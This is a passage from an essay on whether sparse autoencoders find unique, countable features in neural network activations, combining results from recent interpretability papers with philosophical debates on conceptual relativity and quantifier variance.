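Their uniqueness theorem also requires the texts to be varied enough, a condition they call *K-richness*. Every set of K atoms must occur together, and their strengths must vary enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains every combination. For example, if K = 2 and we plot the strength of French against the strength of dog, the points must not all fall on a finite number of lines through the origin.

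Now consider a rival dictionary of size m that also rebuilds every vector exactly, uses at most k directions per text, and meets the corresponding condition on angles. Peng and colleagues prove that:

- k can't be smaller than K, whatever the size of the rival
- if k = K and m = M, the rival is the atomic dictionary itself, apart from order
- if m is smaller than M, k must be at least 2K

They illustrate the last point with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" for it. Describing a tree that stands alone then takes two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree". The conventionalist's sum and difference of French and dog have the same problem, since describing a French text that doesn't mention a dog takes both.

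This answers the conventionalist better than a preference for short descriptions does, because it shows that only one description is this short. It doesn't show that the network's later layers use the atoms. It also doesn't apply to rival dictionaries that are at least as large as the atomic one and use more directions per text.

The richness condition can't hold literally. A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length has finitely many possible inputs, so finitely many lines contain all the codes. If there are very many texts, one can treat the condition as a harmless idealization. Mutually exclusive features are a more serious problem. No text begins with both "ab" and "ac", so atoms for these two properties never occur together.

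Features can also imply each other, as "poodle" implies "dog". Suppose the dog direction is (1, 0) and the poodle direction is (0, 1), and that a text has the strengths 3 and 2, so its activation vector is (3, 2). We could instead use (−1, 1) as the poodle direction and raise the dog strength to 5:

$$3\,(1,0)+2\,(0,1)=5\,(1,0)+2\,(-1,1)=(3,\,2)$$

If "poodle" is never active without "dog", this replacement works for every text, and each feature is active on the same texts as before. One can subtract any positive multiple of the dog direction from the poodle direction in this way. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. For hierarchies, their theory therefore predicts which texts activate each feature, but not the direction of the narrower feature.

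### What a dictionary that is too small recovers

Real SAEs may have far fewer directions than there are atoms. Peng and colleagues argue that such SAEs still find the most common atoms, which they call the *recovery principle*. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. If the error of a dictionary of size m is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, the dictionary approximately recovers every atom with

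$$p_i\ge C\,T(m)$$

where the constant C doesn't depend on m or M. The proof assumes that the dictionary uses the correct K and that every atom sometimes occurs without any given other atom. A separate theorem covers simple hierarchies.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as √m. Even with C = 1, a dictionary of 4,096 atoms would have only 64 guaranteed. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger proportion.

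They tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions on the vectors of 90 million texts. In the SAEs with 4,096 directions, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron ones had a match in every larger SAE. When they matched features by the texts that activate them instead of by their directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

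They also trained SAEs with 16,384 directions on five collections of texts, some of which overlapped. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal axes, which they used as a baseline, matched in at most 15% of cases and typically in about 1%. But this baseline is easy to beat, because principal axes with nearly equal variances can change a lot when the data change slightly.

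Their criterion for a match was a cosine of at least 0.7, or an angle of up to 45.6 degrees. That is far above chance, since the nearest of 131,072 random directions in Gemini's 3,072 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.08. But a half-and-half mixture of two features can also meet the criterion. If the directions for French and dog are perpendicular, their sum is 45 degrees from both. An SAE that had learned the sum and difference would therefore count as a complete match for one that had learned French and dog, with the sum paired with dog and the difference with French.

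Peng and colleagues also made a stricter comparison, which rules out this explanation for the shared directions. They counted a pair only if neither direction had any other possible partner, which would exclude the sum and difference. Between 25% and 57% of directions still matched across the collections.

The theory's predictions about residual streams remain untested. Embedding models may suit the theory particularly well, since their training rewards vectors that summarize a text's content. The results also don't show that all models share a single set of features. Between the largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs, about 11,000 of the 131,072 features matched with a correlation of at least 0.7 between their strengths.

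### Different seeds, different features

Evidence from language models' activations gives less support to the idea that sparsity fixes the directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with about 131,000 directions, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. They saw the same problem in several layers of three language models and with two datasets. They concluded that an SAE gives "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of the features the model uses.

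The 30% and 70% figures are compatible if the most common features are stable and the rest are not. Seventy percent of 4,096 directions is about 2,900, or 2% of the directions in an SAE with 131,072. Most of a small SAE's features can therefore reappear in larger SAEs even when two large SAEs differ in most of theirs. The recovery principle predicts this pattern.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each SAE feature would have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. Stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms of the text.

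But different seeds found the same low-dimensional subspaces and divided them into directions differently, so the unstable features weren't just noise. In a synthetic model with known features, Gerasimov and colleagues showed that an SAE can recover the subspace of a feature that occupies several dimensions without fixing particular directions inside it. If the vectors fill a plane as evenly as the circle that left Thurstone unconvinced, one seed may give directions at 0 and 60 degrees and another at 30 and 90. In that case, the activations determine the plane but not the directions within it.

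The SAE's settings also affect stability. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the strengths agreed more across seeds than *TopK* SAEs, which keep the k largest strengths and set the others to zero. This held even when both kinds had the same number of active features.

### Splitting, absorption and the analyst's settings

Changing the size of an SAE can also change its features. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into several in a larger SAE, including one for digits in base64 and one for letters. This is called *feature splitting*. In *feature absorption*, the broad feature remains but no longer activates on examples that a narrower feature covers.

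Both can happen even if the network represents the broad and the narrow property separately. Return to the dog direction (1, 0) and the poodle direction (0, 1), and suppose that a text about a poodle has a strength of 1 along each:

| Dictionary | Poodle text | Active directions | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0 and 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

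The dictionary in the bottom row reconstructs the vector just as well and is sparser by either measure. Its poodle direction includes the dog direction, and its dog direction is inactive on poodles. If every breed gets a direction of this kind, the dictionary no longer has a feature for dogs in general.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a general result: if a dictionary is trained with a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths, then at the optimum no feature is active only when another one is. A poodle feature that is active only when a dog feature is active breaks this rule, so training removes the hierarchy. Dorrell concludes that feature splitting isn't evidence that the network lacks hierarchies.

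In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues argued that SAEs don't find a canonical set of units. They trained a second SAE on the directions of the first and found that it could break many of them down further. For example, one for Einstein combined directions for scientist, Germany and famous person. Peng and colleagues would call such a direction a "molecule", a mixture of atoms that a limited SAE merges because they often occur together. On their theory, a large enough SAE with the right sparsity should separate the atoms.

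They followed this process for words beginning with "a" in the Gemini SAEs. The table gives the share of words with each beginning that activated the main "a" feature:

| SAE size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, "ab", "ap" and "as" had their own features, each mixed with some of the "a" direction. In the largest SAE, the broad feature reappeared alongside the narrow ones. However, the larger SAEs also had a higher limit on active features, 128 instead of 32. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the higher limit, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features.

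Dorrell predicts the opposite for very large dictionaries, that widening them refines the features until each ray of data, meaning each direction in which an activation vector points, has its own. The reason is simple if the dictionary must rebuild every vector exactly. Directions of length 1 with positive strengths satisfy

$$\sum_i f_i\;\ge\;\Big\lVert\sum_i f_i\,d_i\Big\rVert=\lVert h\rVert$$

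and the two sides are equal only if all the active directions point along h. The cheapest dictionary therefore contains a separate direction for every vector, apart from vectors that point the same way.

The two predictions rest on different definitions of sparsity. Dorrell's penalty grows with the total strength of the active directions, so merging dog and poodle into one direction always reduces it. Peng and colleagues instead limit the number of active directions, so using both adds no penalty as long as the text stays within the limit. Their condition on the atoms also rules out a dictionary full of nearly parallel directions. Whether a broad feature survives at large sizes can therefore depend on the analyst's choice of objective, even for the same network.

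Nobody knows the correct limit K for a real model. Peng and colleagues suggest that overlapping directions for related features may be a sign that K was too low. For the features that best detected words by their first letters, the median cosine between two directions fell from 0.144 at size 32,768 to 0.008 at size 131,072. K also doubled between these sizes, so either change could have caused the fall.

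The directions an SAE finds also depend on the choice of texts. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfied the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data, but increasingly violated them as the data differed more from it. Peng and colleagues found many shared directions across their collections, but between 41% and 74% had no match. The more consistently SAE directions recur under such changes, the more they are statistically privileged rather than dependent on the analyst's choices.

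### When training misses the unique solution

The uniqueness theorems describe what a perfect solution must look like, but they don't establish whether an SAE will find it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified SAE that uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. If the true directions form pairs of opposites or regular polygons, as in the toy models of superposition, an SAE that uses exactly these directions minimizes the training error, though it can still get the features' strengths wrong.

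One of their examples uses the three directions from the beginning of this section, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE takes the dot product of the activation vector with each direction and applies a ReLU, which gives 0.3, 0 and 0. The example is a little unfair, because no method could recover all three features. The directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength gives the same vector with strengths 0.4, 0.2 and 0. But a method that looked for the sparsest code with no negative strengths would find the first two features, while the SAE finds only one.

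Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE has a unique solution, which recovers the true features, in the limit where features are so rare that at most one is active at a time. They also assume that no two feature directions form an acute angle. A space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d such directions, so the theorem doesn't apply to the pentagon from the toy models, which has five directions in two dimensions, or to a network with many times more features than dimensions.

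In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on simulated data built from 100 random directions in 80 dimensions. Only five directions were active at a time, so the spark condition held comfortably. Ordinary SAEs of the right size and sparsity had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 with the true directions, even after the best possible matching. Two SAEs trained with different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with each other. Disagreement between seeds therefore doesn't show that the activations lack a unique sparse dictionary.

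Interpretable features don't show that training has found such a dictionary either. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting positions scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### SAEs designed to be identifiable

Wang and colleagues tried to close the gap between the theorems and SAE training with an *ordered SAE*, which has to rebuild the activations from only its first few directions, with the number changing at random during training. This pushes the most useful features to the front of the list. In the simulation, the average cosine with the true directions rose to 0.81. On Gemma 2 2B, the features near the front agreed better across seeds than those of similar SAEs that order their features only in groups, but the whole dictionary agreed less well.

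In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that even if two SAEs share the same dictionary of directions and rebuild the activations equally well, they can activate different features on the same input. The two ways of writing (2, 1) near the beginning of this section are a small example. They also prove that both the directions and the strengths will nearly agree if the SAEs rebuild the activations accurately, directions that occur together are close to perpendicular, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

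They made three changes to a TopK SAE, adding them one at a time. They allowed negative strengths, then added a penalty that pushes directions likely to interfere with each other towards being perpendicular, and finally replaced the single-step encoder with one that refines the strengths in five steps. To measure agreement, they trained pairs of SAEs with different seeds and divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. They tried this on synthetic data with 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions, on the language model Pythia-160M, and on the image model DINOv2:

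| SAE | Agreement, synthetic data | Agreement, Pythia | Agreement, DINOv2 | Error, synthetic data | Error, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 | 0.447 | 0.166 |
| With negative strengths | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 | 0.318 | 0.177 |
| With the penalty too | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 | 0.318 | 0.179 |
| With all three changes | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 | 0.001 | 0.148 |

The full set of changes produced almost perfect agreement on the synthetic data but the least agreement of all on both real models, even though it reconstructed Pythia's activations most accurately. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training. Another possibility is that real activations aren't sums of a few fixed directions, in which case there may be no unique dictionary to find. Their theorem guarantees exact agreement only as the error approaches zero, and the error on Pythia was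 about 150 times that on the synthetic data.

Nelson and colleagues picture an SAE as covering a curved surface with flat patches. A larger dictionary could cover the same surface with more and smaller patches, just as a hexagon or a dodecagon can approximate a circle, which has no corners. Peng and colleagues reply to this kind of worry that curved shapes can also arise from fixed atoms whose strengths are correlated. In their SAEs, small sets of features were enough to reproduce the curved arrangements of dates and colours.

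## How many features does a network have?

The designer of an SAE chooses its size, so the size doesn't tell us how many features the network has. Shi and colleagues treat that number as unknown, and they call an SAE's units "latents" rather than "features" because showing that a latent is a feature takes further evidence. But the number might depend on how one chooses to describe the network, and then there would be no single number for an experiment to find.

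Consider a layer with two dimensions and the three directions from the previous section, (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5). Suppose every text has exactly one of three properties: it is in French, it mentions a dog, or it is a poem. French texts have activation vectors along the first direction, dog texts along the second and poems along the third. How many features does this layer have?

| What counts as a feature | Number |
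|---|---|
| A coordinate | 2 |
| A direction in the sparsest dictionary | 3 |
| A property, or any combination such as "in French or about a dog" | 7 |
| Any direction that one can read with a dot product | Unlimited |

The seven properties are the three single ones, the three pairs and all three together. The combinations are properties of texts, not additional feature directions. Adding the French and dog directions gives (0.87, 0.5), which points directly opposite to the poem direction. The activations still carry information about every combination. For example, the combined strength of all three properties is the length of the activation vector.

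### Three objects or seven

The figures three and seven come from Hilary Putnam's *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987). Putnam imagines a world that contains just three individuals. Most people would count three objects in it. But a follower of Stanisław Leśniewski, the Polish logician who wrote the first formal theory of parts and wholes, also counts the sum of any two objects as an object, which makes seven. With n individuals, there are 2ⁿ − 1 objects. For an SAE with 4,096 directions, this rule gives a number with 1,234 digits.

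Putnam's thesis of *conceptual relativity* is that it makes no sense to ask how many objects there really are before deciding how to use the word "object". *Conceptual Relativity Meets Realism in Metaphysics* (Marvan, 2016) describes the thesis as covering cases in which two descriptions seem to contradict each other but one can translate each into the other. Suppose the first individual is red and the second is black. The logician says there is an object that is partly red and partly black. Someone who rejects sums can report the same fact by saying there is a red object and a different object that is black.

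The two descriptions must also be about the same thing, because a theory of genetics and a theory of numbers might be formally convertible into each other even though they are about different things. The toy layer meets both requirements. "The activation vector is (1.73, −1)" and "dog has strength 2 and the others are absent" describe the same state, and one can work out either from the other.

Marvan contrasts this with *conceptual pluralism*, Putnam's view that particle physics and everyday talk of chairs both correctly describe the furniture in a room. One can't convert everyday claims into physics, but the two don't conflict. The explanatory pluralism in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* is closer to this view. It is modeled on biology, where the firing of a nerve cell is one step in a large mechanism and is itself produced by a smaller mechanism of ion channels, so biologists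 can count cells at one level and channels at another.

Critics doubt that Putnam's two descriptions even seem to conflict. If the two speakers mean different things by "object", their disagreement is only verbal, and if they mean the same thing, one of them is wrong. Putnam replied that the word keeps its meaning but has different uses, just as one can say "there is too much coffee on the table" about full mugs, a spill or bags of beans. The comparison doesn't help much, because someone complaining about mugs and someone complaining about bags don't even seem to contradict each other. Peter van Inwagen had a different objection, that if there is no such thing as the sum of a cat and a dog, no convention can produce one.

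Marvan thinks physics offers better examples. In some quantum models, physicists can rewrite a system of fermions as a system of bosons, or the reverse, although the two kinds of particle have very different properties. In these models one description replaces the other, whereas Leśniewski's follower accepts the original three objects and adds four.

The conventionalist's sum and difference of French and dog resemble the physics case, since this pair of features can be converted into French and dog and back, and neither pair contains the other. But both pairs have two features, so if this is conceptual relativity, it concerns which features there are, not how many.

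### From frameworks to quantifiers

Rudolf Carnap's *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950) contains a precursor of Putnam's idea. Carnap held that before people can talk about a new kind of entity, they need a system of rules for doing so, which he called a linguistic framework. An *internal* question is asked within those rules. Carnap's example is whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk, which we settle by looking. An *external* question is whether the framework's entities are real at all. Carnap thought this made sense only as a practical question about whether to adopt the framework.

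This applies easily to networks. Once researchers agree to count a particular SAE's directions as features, they can test whether one of them represents French. Whether those directions are "really" the features would be an external question, and the answer would depend on what the SAE is useful for.

But it isn't clear that an SAE is a framework in Carnap's sense. *Carnapian frameworks* (Broughton, 2021) discusses Matti Eklund's interpretation, on which a framework is just a natural language such as English. Researchers who study neurons and researchers who study SAEs both speak English. If Eklund is right, their disagreement about which things are features is over an ordinary internal question.

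Eli Hirsch shifted the question to what "there is" means. Logicians call "there is" and "all" quantifiers, and his view is called *quantifier variance*, after his *Quantifier variance and realism* (2002). In *Quantifier Variance*, Hirsch and Warren define an existential quantifier by its role in inference. For example, "there is something red" must follow from "a is red", whatever a is. They hold that many possible expressions have this role but differ in meaning.

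One philosopher might say that only particles exist, and another that any collection of particles makes up a further object. Hirsch and Warren would interpret each charitably, as speaking a language in which what they typically say is true. "There are chairs" would then be false in the first philosopher's language and true in the second's.

This is *modest* variance, which even some opponents accept. *Strong* variance adds that neither language describes reality better if the two are equivalent. They are equivalent if each sentence of one has a counterpart in the other that is true in exactly the same possible circumstances. On the strong view, the dispute about chairs is merely verbal.

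None of these authors discusses how many features a network has, so the applications to networks here extend their ideas. Hirsch and Warren do list the posits of cognitive science among the topics to which others could apply quantifier variance. But Rossberg (2008), a critic, notes that Hirsch doesn't apply the view to abstract objects or to disputes that experiments can settle. Directions in activation space are arguably abstract, and an experiment can settle whether deleting a direction makes a model worse at French.

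### Count what?

A simpler diagnosis is that the question is incomplete. Gottlob Frege pointed out in 1884 that if you hand someone a pile of playing cards and ask for the number, they can't answer until they know whether you mean cards or packs. A number belongs to a concept, such as "card in this pile". The same idea underlies Hume's Principle, which Theodore Sider discusses in *NeoFregeanism and Quantifier Variance* (2007). Under this principle, the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and Gs can be paired one to one. Philosophers call a noun a *sortal* if it specifies what counts as one item. "Card" is a sortal, but "thing" arguably isn't.

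There is no settled way yet to count a network's features because researchers use the word "feature" in several ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* distinguishes two of them. A feature can be a *vehicle*, which is a part of the network such as a neuron or a direction, or a *content*, which is the property of the input that the vehicle represents. If two directions in a network both represent French, they count as two vehicles but one content.

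*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines features more strictly, as the fundamental units of a network's representations that can't be disentangled into simpler factors. This definition would exclude "in French or about a dog" and leave three features in the toy layer.

However, whether something can be split depends on the permitted operations. With negative strengths, even the French direction is a combination of the other two:

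$$(0,\,1)=-(0.87,\,-0.5)-(-0.87,\,-0.5)$$

The definition gives three features only with the extra rule that strengths can't be negative, which ensures that none of the three directions is a combination of the others.

The same difficulty arises in real models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) could split many latents further, even those of large SAEs. They also inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, which they call *stitching*, and found that some carried information the smaller SAE had missed. They suggest either looking for canonical units by other methods or choosing the SAE's size to suit the task.

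Peng and colleagues, however, found a case where a larger SAE seems closer to the simple units. In their SAE with 4,096 directions, a single feature responded to "transform", including in mathematics, and to questions about the Transformers toy franchise. Their SAE with 131,072 directions had separate features for the franchise and for electrical transformers. Leask's result shows that larger SAEs don't always get closer to simple units, but it doesn't rule out a set of indivisible units.

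The different counts for the toy layer don't conflict once we say what we are counting. The layer has two coordinates, three sparse directions and seven combinations of properties, just as a pile can contain 52 cards and one pack. Putnam's example is harder to resolve this way because both speakers claim to be counting absolutely everything.

### Unsettled cut-offs

Even a good sortal can leave borderline cases. Everyone knows roughly what a hill is, but the number of hills in Scotland depends on how high a bump has to be to count as one. Similarly, the number of features in a network depends on how rare a feature can be and still count.

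Suppose that the most common feature occurs in 10% of texts and that a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank. Then 316 features occur in at least one text in a million, and about 3,162 occur in at least one in a hundred million. Neither is the true count, because both follow from the same facts about the network and differ only in the minimum frequency chosen.

The count also depends on whether features can have negative strengths. Suppose one direction stands for formality, with positive values for formal texts and negative values for informal ones. An SAE with a ReLU needs two opposite directions to represent this, while an SAE that allows negative strengths needs only one. If all three lines in the toy layer extended in both directions like this, there would be 3 features and 7 combinations with negative strengths allowed, and 6 features and 63 combinations without them.

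Hierarchies of features are partly empirical, not just a matter of choice. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of a broad and a narrower feature in their largest Gemini SAE, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. One could regard "food" as the sum of all its narrower features, like the extra objects in Putnam's world, which don't change anything else in it. In the theory of atomic features, however, a broad feature has its own direction and strength. If the strength of food varies separately from that of potatoes, the activation vectors of potato texts spread over a plane instead of lying along a line.

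### A disagreement about "feature" or about "exists"?

*Ontological Realism* (Sider, 2009) provides a way to check whether quantifier variance explains any of the disagreement about the toy layer. If two people argue about whether geese live by "the bank", and one means a river bank and the other a financial bank, they are using a predicate differently. New terms such as "river bank" end the argument, and both sides accept the translation. Disputes about composite objects are different. Philosophers disagree about whether "there are at least three things" is true in a world with exactly two particles. That sentence contains no word like "table" or "bank" that the two sides could be using differently, so if the dispute is verbal, they must mean different things by "there are".

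By this test, the disagreement about features is like the one about the bank. Someone who counts neurons and someone who counts SAE directions can agree that the plane contains infinitely many directions, that the activation vectors lie along three of them, and that the texts have seven combinations of properties. They disagree only about which of these to call "features". If they say "coordinate" and "sparse direction" instead, they can only disagree about which is more useful or more important to the network.

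Sider calls the translations that quantifier variance needs "hostile" because neither side in the dispute about objects would accept them. By contrast, a researcher who counts neurons has no reason to reject the phrase "sparse direction".

Someone who thinks that networks have no features, only numbers, differs from the philosopher who believes only in particles. This person can accept that directions exist but denies that they represent anything, so the disputed word is "represent". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives three conditions for representation. The activations must carry information about something, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the thing the information is about. Two people could disagree about these conditions while meaning the same thing by "exists".

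### The collapse argument

One objection to quantifier variance is that two different existential quantifiers can't both follow the usual rules. Suppose that one language contains two of them, ∃₁ and ∃₂. If ∃₁ tells us that something is a bunny, we can give it a name:

$$\exists_1 x\,\mathrm{Bunny}(x)\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{Bunny}(a)\;\Rightarrow\;\exists_2 x\,\mathrm{Bunny}(x)$$

The last step uses the rule that whatever is true of a named thing is true of something. The argument also works in the other direction, so the two quantifiers are equivalent. This is the *collapse argument*, based on a 1982 argument by J. H. Harris.

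Hirsch and Warren accept this version but say that it concerns two quantifiers inside one language, while their view concerns different languages. A philosopher who believes only in particles can admit that "Bugs is a bunny" is true in a rival's language without having to conclude, in their own language, that Bugs or anything else is a bunny. Similarly, if another community calls sharks "dogs", their sentence "dogs live in the water" is true, but we can't conclude that dogs live in the water. Either conclusion would use a sentence that we are only entitled to mention.

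This reply answers the argument as stated, but critics can still ask how the philosopher can explain what the rival's sentence means. Hirsch and Warren maintain that the philosopher can do so with set theory, in a complicated way, without accepting the rival's objects.

No such technique is necessary for features. One language can contain both "there is a neuron that responds to French" and "there is an SAE direction that responds to French" without making them equivalent. The second sentence follows from "direction a responds to French" only if a is in the SAE's dictionary. These are ordinary quantifiers with a restriction, as in "there is a book in this room". Sider stresses that quantifier variance can't be restriction of this kind, because someone who says that there are no tables can't describe a rival's language as covering a larger domain that includes tables. But a researcher who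 studies only neurons can say that there are other directions.

### Does a network have joints?

Sider agrees that "exists" could have many meanings, but he thinks one is best because it matches the structure of the world, or "carves at the joints". His example is a solid block that is red on one side of a plane and blue on the other. Every plane through the block divides it in two, and one can say true things about each division, but the colour changes at only one plane. Anyone who ignored that plane would miss something about the block.

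Sider extends this from planes and properties to logical words. He argues that we have reason to think the vocabulary of our most successful theories matches the world's structure, and that every successful theory uses quantifiers. Hirsch and Warren reply that adding a special phrase to express the best meaning, such as "in reality", doesn't help. If sentences with that phrase have clear truth conditions, we can again interpret each side as speaking truly in its own language. If they don't, the dispute is unclear. Sider would answer that what speakers mean depends on the world's structure as well as on charity. The two sides would still disagree about whether there is such structure for "exists" to match.

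Interpretability researchers use the same metaphor. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) asks how to carve a network "at its joints" and argues that dividing it into neurons, attention heads and layers doesn't achieve this. The question is which meaning of "feature" best fits the network's structure, so the answer doesn't depend on whether "exists" has a best meaning. Hirsch also accepts that some predicates fit the world better than others.

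Activation space resembles Sider's block in that every plane through it defines a yes-or-no classifier, but it may be that no plane or direction is special. Sider's example of missing structure is simultaneity in relativity, where space-time can be sliced into moments in many ways and none is distinguished. Similarly, if activations are whitened and have a Gaussian distribution, their statistics alone do not distinguish any direction.

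The architecturally privileged basis of a ReLU layer reflects real structure in the layer. But counting its directions gives the number of neurons, which equals the number of features only if each neuron represents exactly one feature.

The unique efficient dictionary is a better candidate. One might object that efficiency is a property of descriptions, not of the thing described. Sider similarly says that the length of an expression doesn't make its meaning natural or unnatural. Nelson Goodman's word "grue" applies to things that are green before a certain date and blue after it, and "bleen" to the reverse. Defining "grue" and "bleen" in our language takes as many words as defining "green" and "blue" would in a language that started with "grue" and "bleen", so shortness alone is no reason to prefer either pair.

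Peng and colleagues' theorem largely avoids this problem because it allows a rival dictionary to use any directions as its basic elements. But it covers only linear dictionaries with non-negative strengths and well-separated directions, and it is a judgment call that these are the right dictionaries to compare.

Peng and colleagues suggest that a similar pressure explains why nearly all human languages have words for things like rivers, knees and the colour red. If so, people with different needs can independently form some of the same concepts. This supports the idea of joints for nouns and adjectives, but it has no bearing on quantifiers.

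David Lewis, whose ideas Sider builds on, connected natural properties with laws and causes. By that standard, we should ask what the network does with a direction, not only whether the direction allows an efficient description. Marvan reports a similar objection to Putnam's sums, which is that the sum of someone's nose and the Eiffel Tower plays no part in any scientific law, so it isn't on a par with ordinary objects.

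The combination "in French or about a dog" may or may not be idle in this way. Suppose that a neuron reads the toy layer with the weights (1.73, 1), followed by a ReLU. For texts with strength 1, its values are:

| Text | Input to the neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 | 1 |
| Poem | −1.5 − 0.5 = −2 | 0 |

This neuron detects exactly that combination. If many later neurons depended on its output, we would have good reason to count the combination as a fourth feature, one that the network computes from the layer. If no neuron did anything similar, we would have no such reason. The layer's activations are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from their statistics alone whether to count three features or four.

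*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defends the reality of features with the *no-miracles argument*, which philosophers use to defend belief in electrons. According to this argument, a theory's success would be a miracle if the things it describes didn't exist. The paper admits there may be no direct test of whether a feature is real. The argument gives some support for thinking that successful explanations describe something real in a network. But it can't determine how many features there are when two descriptions can be converted into each other and are equally successful, because it supports both equally.

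Different criteria could also pick out different directions as the natural ones. A layer's neurons might lie along one set of directions, its sparse dictionary along a second, and the largest effects on the output might come from a third. Sider allows for comparisons such as "more natural than", so one direction can be a better candidate than another without being a perfect one. But if the criteria rank the candidates differently, "how many features?" has several good answers, and anyone who gives one has to say which criterion they used.

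### What it means to exist relative to a basis

Changing the axes can't bring a feature into existence, so the claim that a feature exists relative to one basis but not another can't be literally true. In the toy layer, if the axes lie along the French and dog directions, the poem direction has the coordinates (−1, −1), so there is no poem axis. If they lie along the French and poem directions, there is no dog axis. The network responds to dogs and poems in the same way whichever axes we choose.

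A better reading is that a feature's direction lies along an axis of the basis. This is a relation between a direction and a basis, just as "north of" is a relation between two places. Edinburgh is north of London but not of Oslo, and its existence doesn't depend on either city. In the earlier example, the French direction (0.6, 0.8) lies along an axis of the rotated basis but not of the stored one, and this is true whichever of the two bases we use to describe it.

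An SAE is the result of a training procedure, so "this feature exists in the larger SAE but not in the smaller one" means that training with certain data and settings produced a direction for the property in one case but not in the other. If both SAEs were trained on the same network, training found different sets of directions in the same activations.

The handbook chapter *Quantifier variance* explains why even quantifier variance doesn't imply that a feature's existence depends on the vocabulary people adopt. If we spoke a language in which "there are no tables" was true, there would still be just as many tables. Likewise, suppose that researchers reserved "feature" for neurons and that no neuron responded to French. They could then truly say "there is no French feature", but deleting the French direction would still make the model worse at French.

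Putnam ended up with a similar combination of views. He gave up the claim that people divide the world into objects by describing it, but *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* notes that he never accepted that the world has a uniquely correct representation. One can likewise hold that a network's features depend on its training, as national borders depend on governments, and not on the basis in which somebody later writes them down, even if there is more than one correct way to count them.
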